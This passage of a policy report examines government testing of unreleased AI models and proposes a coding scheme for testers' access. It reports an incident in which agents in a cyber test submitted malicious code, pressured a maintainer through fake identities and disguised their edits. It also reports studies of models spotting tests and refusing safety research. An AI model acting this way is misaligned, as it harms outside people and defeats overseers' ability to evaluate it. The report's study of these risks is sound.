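Both companies had reason to present these partnerships favourably, and neither described a comparison team working with the finished product alone. A good team with only a chat window might have found some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI thought some would have been much harder to find that way, which also means a real attacker might never have found them. Still, both companies changed their systems because of the findings. Neither account mentions testers fine-tuning the models or having access to weights or training data, so the evidence is good for the middle levels of depth and much thinner for the deepest.

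### The July 2026 incident

Testing with protections off can go wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI cyber test acted against real people and organisations on the internet, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, and left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs.

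In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, an agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

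The institute found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed the problem because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and they stopped every run within about an hour. No agent had broken out of its test environment, since the institute had provided the internet connection.

Several mistakes contributed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and the institute had no system for watching the runs live. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were adequate. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted it hadn't revisited the decision quickly enough.

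The incident is a weak argument against removing safeguards, because testers can do that without a live internet connection. It is a much better argument against assuming that a model is safe with a government tester. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the incident also led staff to pause their riskiest cyber tests, and that they could resume most evaluation work only around the end of September, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

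### Why Mythos 5 attacked

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the information available to the model could explain this mistake.

During a long task, software condenses the record so far into a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16 additions, though, it attacked in every run they observed. When the summary also included an explicit instruction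 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A tester who had only asked questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 respected the limits of its task. The investigators could compare its answers with its actions and full reasoning, and they considered the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident. They found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The investigators suspected that its training had favoured finishing tasks, but they couldn't confirm this without knowing more about how Anthropic had trained it.

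They also built 100 simulated cyber tasks to see how often eight models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
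| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks without delivering them, which Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's reasoning shows that it held back mostly because the attack looked impractical, so it might go ahead in an easier setting.

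### Models that recognise tests

The zero for Opus 5.5 isn't entirely reassuring either. Newer Anthropic models often reasoned that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended), while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behaved better or had become better at spotting the test.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it sees no victim. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before its public release, simulating every action, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but in 89% of runs in the 100-task comparison it stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI accepts in *Evaluating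 Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that this awareness may have caused some of the attacks. It still found them concerning, and the targets, though imaginary, were outside the task.

The July incident made this problem harder to avoid. A simulation is safer for real people than a live internet connection, but it is less convincing because it gives the model more signs that it is being tested.

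An earlier study suggests that better design helps, but only partly. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5) would sabotage safety research. Staff ran the tests in an environment they had built to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. When they ran ordinary tasks from the institute's own work through it, the models couldn't reliably distinguish them from real use. But the models could still pick out the alignment tests when asked to, so they were recognising the tests from the tasks themselves.

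None of the three models sabotaged anything, although Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with certain safety research. Staff warned that their method could miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success.

Access to a model's reasoning helps testers notice when it recognises a test, but the model may recognise one without mentioning it there. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned an alignment test while working on 100 tasks. When investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

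Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, might help more. Charnock and colleagues include them in what a developer could share. If early checkpoints attacked often, and the attacks stopped at the point in training when the model began to recognise tests, officials would have good reason to distrust the improvement.

### Cost, theft and the case for less access

Deep access takes up the time of a developer's best engineers. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI and met its testers about once a week, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with testers at critical times. Companies of that size can spare the time, but doing so would be harder for a developer with a few dozen engineers.

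Theft is the more serious worry. Even the probabilities of a model's next words can help someone work out its size and design. A malicious tester could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses in its safeguards would be valuable to a thief. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and secure rooms for the most sensitive material. They concede that some newer tools for sharing a model privately are still too slow and cumbersome for large-scale use. Most of these precautions guard against dishonest or careless people, so they would have done little to prevent the July incident, in which the model itself misbehaved.

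There is also a reasonable case for relying on black-box tests where they are good enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and recommends asking where stronger access is necessary. It argues that black-box tests carry fewer risks than deeper access and show how a system will behave in use. This argument is most convincing when testers have the same version as customers and want to know what customers will experience, and less so when they are looking for a dangerous ability behind a safeguard that may soon fail.

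Charnock and colleagues would vary the depth of access by model. For a minor update or a model that poses little risk, they would accept testers having only prompts and basic information. They suggest grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a very large one or when the decision to release depends on the results. But nobody knows how large the jump is until someone has tested the model. Testers could start with prompts and ask for more access if the results look worrying, but they need enough time left to use the extra access.

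### How long testers get

Outside testers often have very little time before release. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues put the time that UK AISI and Apollo Research had with Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week. That is shorter than the lightest round of tests in UK AISI's 2024 estimates. UK AISI may have become faster since, but a few days would still have left little time to follow up a surprising result.

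With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that went wrong. Instead, they use standard questions and existing tools, which find obvious problems. The European Union's code of practice for developers calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times as long as the Sonnet testers had. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards lasted much longer, from May until after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, but it was continuous work on defences that several products shared.

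More time can change testers' conclusions as well as add detail. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and used it to learn how the system worked. Its team later attacked the released product and found two security flaws. At first the team thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

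The team found a serious problem by continuing to test the product after it went on sale. Early access had helped by teaching the team how the system worked.

### Internal use and changing versions

Even a long test window before release may open well after a company has started using the model internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A government that received the model ten days before the announcement would have got it at least 32 days after Anthropic's staff did.

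UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Anthropic found an example in its own cyber tests. A configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet while their instructions described a simulation with no connection, and four incidents followed. Anthropic then searched its records for others and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. It found nothing else as serious. Outside testers couldn't have done this check with even the deepest access to the model alone, because the evidence was in the company's records of what the model had already done.

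The drawback of starting earlier is that the developer may still be changing the model. Over 20 business days it can change enough that the results no longer apply to the version customers get, as the institutes feared with the early version of o1 in 2024. A snapshot from a month before launch is probably a fair guide to what a model knows about chemistry, since that comes mostly from pre-training. It's a poorer guide to safeguards, which developers may still be adjusting in the final days.

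Testers could reduce the problem by running their long tests on an early version and repeating the most important ones on the final version. Suppose an early snapshot solves 40 of 100 cyber tasks in a three-week test. Two days before launch, testers rerun 20 of those tasks, 8 of which the snapshot had solved, and the final version solves 15. They would know that the first score was out of date, but they wouldn't have time to find out why. The second test would be useful only if the developer finished the model early enough to leave a gap before launch and told the testers what it had changed.

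## How to code access in a scenario

Coding means using a stated rule to assign a real or imagined case to a defined level of a variable. Scenario authors already code variables such as the speed of AI progress, but they have mostly treated government access to unreleased models as part of the story.

### Access in published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its unreleased Agent-2 model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. No law requires this, but OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is almost the only body that could stop it. OpenBrain had also promised British testers access to models before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so they get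 nothing. In July, it gives outside evaluators a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, a week before launch. After one evaluator fine-tunes the model on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs alarmingly effective instructions. A month later, the US government gives its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, limited access to Agent-3.

The details are plausible, and the British episode depends on the same ambiguity in "deployment" that causes problems in real agreements. But the scenario doesn't define levels of access, so a reader can't easily work out what would have changed if the evaluators had had a month. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later variant from the same group, the AI Futures Project, names two main "independent variables" and lists the US government's reaction among the more minor changes.

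The British government's scenarios come closer to a coded variable. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), produced with UK AISI, builds five futures from six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. One uncertainty is "Distribution and model access", but its score reflects how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how open models compare with closed ones, and what the public can afford, so a future in which British officials test every new model could get the same score as one in which they test none.

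Government access appears in the text of the most extreme future, Take-Off. At first, only the US government has the leading systems. Five Eyes allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets the systems several months after that. The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. That is a good reason to omit a British testing law, but not an American decision to share or withhold models, which British ministers can influence but don't control.

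The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places its five scenarios on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal with total research transparency, which would go much further than letting officials test models before release.

*AI 2027*, the British scenarios and the European ones therefore all lack a coded variable for government access. The scheme below is a proposal based on real cases from 2023 to 2026, and another author could reasonably code access differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying the triggers for rethinking a plan to observable indicators, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. The scheme follows that advice by using observable facts, such as "testers had the model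 for 28 days before the first customer did", instead of judgments such as "officials have good access".

### The unit and the coverage

The simplest unit to code is one government's access to one developer's model. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore produces two entries, one for the United States and one for the United Kingdom. A country's record for a year is a list of these entries, including entries for models its testers never received.

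Coverage is the set of developers whose models the government can test. An author should set the list of frontier developers first, then mark which ones are covered. Sexton's list from May 2026 has seven companies. CAISI had agreements with five developers that month, but only four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) are on the list, so its coverage was four out of seven. It had no agreements with the other three, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

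Which companies are covered matters as much as the fraction covered. Covering four out of seven companies leaves a serious gap if the missing three include the one with the best model, and a small gap if all three are a year behind. The scenario should also list exempt types of model, such as the open models that the American framework reportedly leaves out.

### Levels for depth and timing

Both scales run from 0 to 4.

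| Level | Depth: what testers can do | Timing: when they get the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | After release, or never |
| 1 | Send prompts to the version that customers get | Less than 14 days before release |
| 2 | Also test a version with reduced or no safeguards | 14 to 27 days before release |
| 3 | Also see what customers can't, such as full reasoning or safeguard scores | 28 days or more before release |
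| 4 | Also fine-tune the model or run calculations on its weights | As level 3, and before the company's staff start using it generally |

The timing boundaries come from real testing schedules. Fourteen days should be enough for the British institute's lightest round of testing, and 28 calendar days match the 20 business days in the European code of practice.

The pre-release access period starts when testers can run their tests, so a week spent repairing a faulty connection doesn't count. It ends when the first outside user gets the model. If selected partners get it before the public, the period ends on the partner date, and the author notes the public date separately. If a company keeps a model for itself indefinitely, access scores a 4 when testers had the model before general use by staff, and a 3 when they got it later but have had it for at least 28 days.

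A team qualifies for a depth level only if it also has all the access listed at the lower levels. A team that can fine-tune a model but can't see its full reasoning gets a 2, with a note about the fine-tuning. This rule loses some information, but without it one author could give a team a 2 and another could give the same team a 4.

The code should reflect the access testers had, not what a company offered. If the evidence establishes only a minimum, the entry is "at least 1". If there is no evidence, the entry is "unknown", never 0, because 0 means testers had no access.

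In *AI 2027*, the evaluators' week with Agent-3-mini gets a 1 for timing, and Britain gets a 0 on both scales for Agent-2. Britain's timing score in *Take-Off* is less obvious. It gets a 3 because its access begins months before the public's, although the American government has had the systems for months by then. An author writing about an allied country should therefore also record how long after the first government it gets the model.

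### Legal basis, on paper and in practice

The legal basis needs two entries. The entry for paper has three values: voluntary and unsigned, voluntary and signed, or a legal duty with a penalty. The entry for practice depends on what has happened:

- *Free* means that a developer has withheld a model without being punished by the government that wanted it.
- *Pressured* means that officials have threatened developers who don't cooperate, or that a developer has changed its plans at their request.
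- *Enforced* means that the government has used a legal power to get a model.
- *Untested* means that none of these has happened.

In the summer of 2026, American access was formally voluntary, but companies were under pressure to grant it. Officials had warned them against avoiding the voluntary route, and OpenAI had limited a launch at officials' request. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal power to demand models but is not publicly known to have used it.

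An author who recorded only the law might overstate how much more safely companies could refuse American testers than European ones. The evidence for "pressured" is indirect, though, because officials acted against a model on sale rather than a refusal to allow testing.

### Who can end it, and at what cost

Revocability is hard to put on a scale, so it is better to record who can end the access, how much notice they must give, what they would lose by ending it, and how long interruptions last.

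An author coding the British interruption of September 2026 would record that either the companies or the White House could end the access, with no public notice period and little loss to themselves. The author would also record a gap of between 17 and about 40 days.

An author should also count the releases in each interruption, because a gap of a few weeks can cost testers several models.

Cost is the best of the four for predicting the next interruption. A party that loses little by ending access will probably do so more readily than one that has to win a vote or give up sales.

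### The cases compared

In this table, "at least" means the upper limit is unknown. "Voluntary" alone means the public record doesn't show whether a signed agreement governed that test.

| Case | Developers | Depth | Timing | On paper | In practice | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2024 | Google DeepMind; three others had not shared models | At least 1 | At least 1 | Voluntary, unsigned | Free | Developer |
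| American memoranda, August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary, signed | Untested | Probably developer; notice unknown |
| Joint tests, late 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | At least 1 | At least 1 | Voluntary | Untested | Developer |
| Safeguard tests, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 3 | Unknown for each model | Voluntary | Untested | Developer |
| British test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Anthropic | At least 1 | 1 | Voluntary | Untested | Developer |
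| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Five developers | Often at least 2 | Unknown | Voluntary, signed | Pressured from June | Probably developer; notice unknown |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unknown | Unknown | At most 3 | Voluntary, terms secret | Pressured | Developer or president |
| American and British tests of Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | At least 1 | 2 or 3 | Voluntary | Pressured in the US after launch | Developer |
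| American preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary | Pressured | Developer |
| Britain and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | Free | Developer or US government |
| EU AI Act, from August 2026 | All that offer models in the EU | Up to 4 | Probably 0 | Legal duty | Untested | EU lawmakers; courts can limit it |

Only one row has an exact figure for both depth and timing, and in that case British testers got no access. Companies and governments have published a good deal about what they tested and found, but much less about the conditions of access. None of the voluntary arrangements has a published notice period or guaranteed minimum testing time.

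The deepest documented access came in the 2025 safeguard tests, from companies that chose to cooperate closely. The EU has formal authority for deeper access, but that access would probably come too late for a warning before release. No government in the table scores at least 3 for both depth and timing on the same model. An author who gives a future government both scores is describing better access than any on the public record, and should explain how it came about.

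The cases also differ in who can interfere with access. In 2024 Britain mainly had to persuade companies. By September 2026 it also had to persuade the US government, although the legal basis of its access had not changed.

### What a short window costs

The levels describe access at one moment, so an author needs some arithmetic to see what they mean over a year. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

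Suppose a full set of tests takes 25 days, the tests have to run one after another, and testers get the model 10 days before release. They finish 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, of their programme before release. If they lose five of the ten days repairing the model's connection to its tools, they finish 20%.

Testers who finish 40% of the tests may find more or less than 40% of the danger, depending on which tests they run first. If the programme consists of five tests of five days each, they complete two. They might find the most serious problem if the test that reveals it comes first, or miss it if that test comes fourth. A scenario with short windows should therefore include how officials choose what to test first.

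### How often access fails

Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing access at each release, and there are 12 releases in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of a year without interruption is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Access that is 90% reliable at each release will therefore probably fail at least once during the year.

An author can't use this to work out how much testing the government misses, because access can return. Suppose lost access has a 50% chance of returning at each later release. Over a long period, losses and returns must balance. If *A* is the share of releases with access, then 0.1 × *A* = 0.5 × (1 − *A*), so *A* = 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 83%. On average, access lasts ten releases and an interruption lasts two.

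So the same government has a 72% chance of at least one interruption in a year and still tests about 10 of 12 models. A scenario should give both figures, because an author will notice whichever one suits the story, the first for a crisis or the second for an arrangement that basically works.

The chance of loss may not stay constant. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between American labs and the federal government to become less adequate as the cost of transparency to companies rises (CNAS 2025). Suppose the chance is 5% for each of the first six releases and 15% for each of the last six. The chance of a year without an interruption is 0.95⁶ × 0.85⁶, again about 28%, but most interruptions now come in the second half of the year, when the models are more capable.

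### Two branches

These values can distinguish two futures that are otherwise identical, with the same companies releasing the same 12 models. In the informal branch, British testers depend on goodwill and get access to each model ten days before release. In the firm branch, the US government has promised that British testers can start when American ones do, and companies have agreed to a 25-day window.

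| | Informal branch | Firm branch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | 10 days | 25 days |
| Share of tests finished when testers have access | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of losing access at each release | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of regaining it at each later release | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 12 releases without an interruption | 28% | 78% |
| Long-run share of releases with access | 83% | 96% |
| Share of all planned testing finished | 33% | 96% |

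The last row multiplies the share of releases with access by the share of tests finished for each.

Suppose the eighth model can shut down an electricity network, and the test that would reveal this takes place between days 11 and 15. In the firm branch, there is a 96% chance that testers have the model. If they do, they find the danger with ten days left, and network operators can start repairs. In the informal branch, testers don't reach that test before release, even if they have access. Officials learn about the danger when someone uses the model to shut down a network, and ministers then rush through a law that isn't needed in the firm branch.

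In this example, the informal government should try to get longer testing windows, which would help far more than regaining access sooner. If it regained access by the next release after every loss, it would have access to 91% of releases but still finish only 36% of its planned testing. If its access stayed as unreliable but each window lasted 25 days, it would finish 83%. The interruptions would probably still get more press coverage than the short windows.

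### When every developer stops at once

The calculations above treat each loss as a separate event, such as one company missing a deadline. But in the interruption of September 2026, a single White House request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose four developers each release a model in the same month, and each has a 10% chance of withholding it from British testers. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the testers get none of the models is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If a single decision in Washington determines all four, the chance is one in ten. The average number of models tested is 3.6 in both cases, so a scenario that gives only the average would not show this thousandfold difference.

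Shared causes also change the pattern of interruptions over a year. Suppose Washington decides four times a year whether Britain can have the next three models, with a 10% chance of refusing each time. The chance of a year without an interruption is 0.9⁴, or 66%, compared with 28% for 12 independent decisions. But each refusal now blocks three models instead of one.

A more serious problem is that the chance of losing a model may depend on how dangerous it is. Officials have the most reason to hold back the models that are best at breaking into computer systems. If a government tests ten of 12 models but the missing two are the strongest, the 83% figure is correct but badly misleading. Scenario writers can give the most capable models a higher chance of loss, or separately record access to the best model each quarter.

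The past is little help in choosing these probabilities, because outsiders can't calculate a rate of loss for Britain without knowing which unreleased models the institute asked for and didn't get. An author should therefore try several values. With a 50% chance of return, a 5% chance of loss gives access to 91% of releases, and a 20% chance of loss gives access to 71%. If the story ends the same way at both values, the exact number doesn't matter.

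### Access without staff or authority

One could object that access is the wrong thing to measure, because a government can receive every model a month early and still be helpless if it has nobody to test them or cannot act on the results.

In *AI 2027*, for example, early access gives American officials time, but they don't do enough with it. They see Agent-2 while it is still secret, and the president responds by adding some security requirements to a defence contract. Chinese spies steal the model anyway.

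CNAS divides the government capacity needed for AI into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Access mainly improves situational awareness. Even then, someone has to pass on what the testers learn, which is why UK AISI lists keeping policymakers informed as one of its three main ways to have an effect.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) offers a practical way to separate these things. It lists what a government might need to do in a crisis and checks each item against a range of scenarios. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, a planner would ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. Access before release might help with detection, but it wouldn't determine which agency is responsible or what powers it needs.

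Their early results support the objection. In most of the cases they assessed, the government couldn't have used the capability in time without preparing beforehand. The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried. They present the ranking as an illustration because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

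The earlier arithmetic can also account for staff shortages. If five companies each submit a model on the same day, with 10-day windows and 25 days of tests per model, a government with one team has 125 days of work and 10 days to do it, so it finishes 8% of the work. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its current budget, and wants the centre to be able to advise senior officials directly.

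Access scores are meant to cover only part of capacity, so an author can add two yes-or-no questions beside them. The first is whether the staff can finish a standard round of tests in the time they have. The second is whether anyone who sees the results can do something useful with them, such as warn a network operator or delay a launch. If either answer is no, early access shouldn't change the outcome of that branch, though the testers may learn something for next time.

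So the objection is a good reason not to use access as a measure of general capacity. But it doesn't justify leaving access out, because staff and authority are also not enough on their own. An agency with 500 testers and the power to block a launch still can't examine a model it doesn't have.

### False precision

Numbered levels can make guesses look like measurements. A model that arrives 27 days before release gets a 2 for timing and one that arrives 28 days before gets a 3, though the extra day makes little difference to testers.

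Coarse levels with written rules reduce this problem. Mengesha and colleagues use yes-or-no questions followed by three-point scales, because when few people are rating, a reliable order is more useful than a detailed but noisy score. They also recommend that one person argue the case in words and another turn the argument into a score, so that any disagreement is about the case rather than how to use the scale. This division of work would also suit coding access. If two people apply the rules to the same evidence and get a 1 and a 3, either the rules are unclear or the evidence is too thin.

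The levels are also easier to interpret because they refer to fixed facts. Twenty-eight days means the same in 2026 and 2030, although testers may need more or less time by 2030. The Government Office for Science instead sets the ends of its scales by what is plausible in 2030, so a future with the lowest capability score still has much better AI than today's. That suits its purpose, but readers have to know it to interpret the score.

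This objection therefore weakens the probabilities much more than the levels. Nobody knows whether the chance of losing access at a release is 2% or 20%, so it would be a mistake to present 83% as a forecast. The figure is useful for showing how an assumption about reliability leads to a result.

### A single index

Adding the depth and timing scores together to rank governments would hide important differences. Suppose a European tester gets complete access to a model the day after release (depth 4, timing 0), while an American tester gets a month of prompt-only access before release (depth 1, timing 3). Both total 4, but the European will eventually understand the model far better, while the American may be able to warn a hospital before anyone can use the model to attack it.

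Multiplying the scores isn't much better, since it gives the European case a zero even though examining a model after release can be useful. How to weight the scores depends on why the government wants access, which can differ between agencies in the same country.

This objection has no good reply, so authors shouldn't use a single index. They can instead set conditions for a particular purpose, as Mengesha and colleagues do when they select capabilities. For a warning about a cyber danger, the conditions might be a depth of at least 2, a timing of at least 2, and access to the most capable model. A government that meets only two of them fails, however high its other scores are. For research into why models misbehave, timing might matter little, but depth would have to be at least 3.

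### Secret terms

Many entries in the table are unknown, and some are unlikely to be filled in soon. For example, while the American testing framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether testers get an unprotected model or only a chat window.

Authors can still learn about access from events. Launch documents often list the governments that tested a model, and a delayed launch or a complaint from a company can reveal pressure that isn't in any agreement. But this evidence is biased, because companies have more reason to publicise successful cooperation than a refusal. Codes based on it will probably overstate how deep and reliable access is.

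Secrecy is much less of a problem for imagined futures, because the author decides what the terms are. It can also be part of the story. If officials and companies know the terms but allied governments don't, the allies may count on access that the terms don't guarantee and discover this only when they don't receive a model.

The objection mostly holds for real cases. Defining levels carefully won't reveal whether American testers had o1 for five days or 25, and comparisons between countries that depend on such details aren't worth making yet. When a scenario starts from the present, the author can run it once with the lowest plausible values and once with the highest. If officials find the danger in time only with the highest values, the outcome depends on terms that the public can't see.
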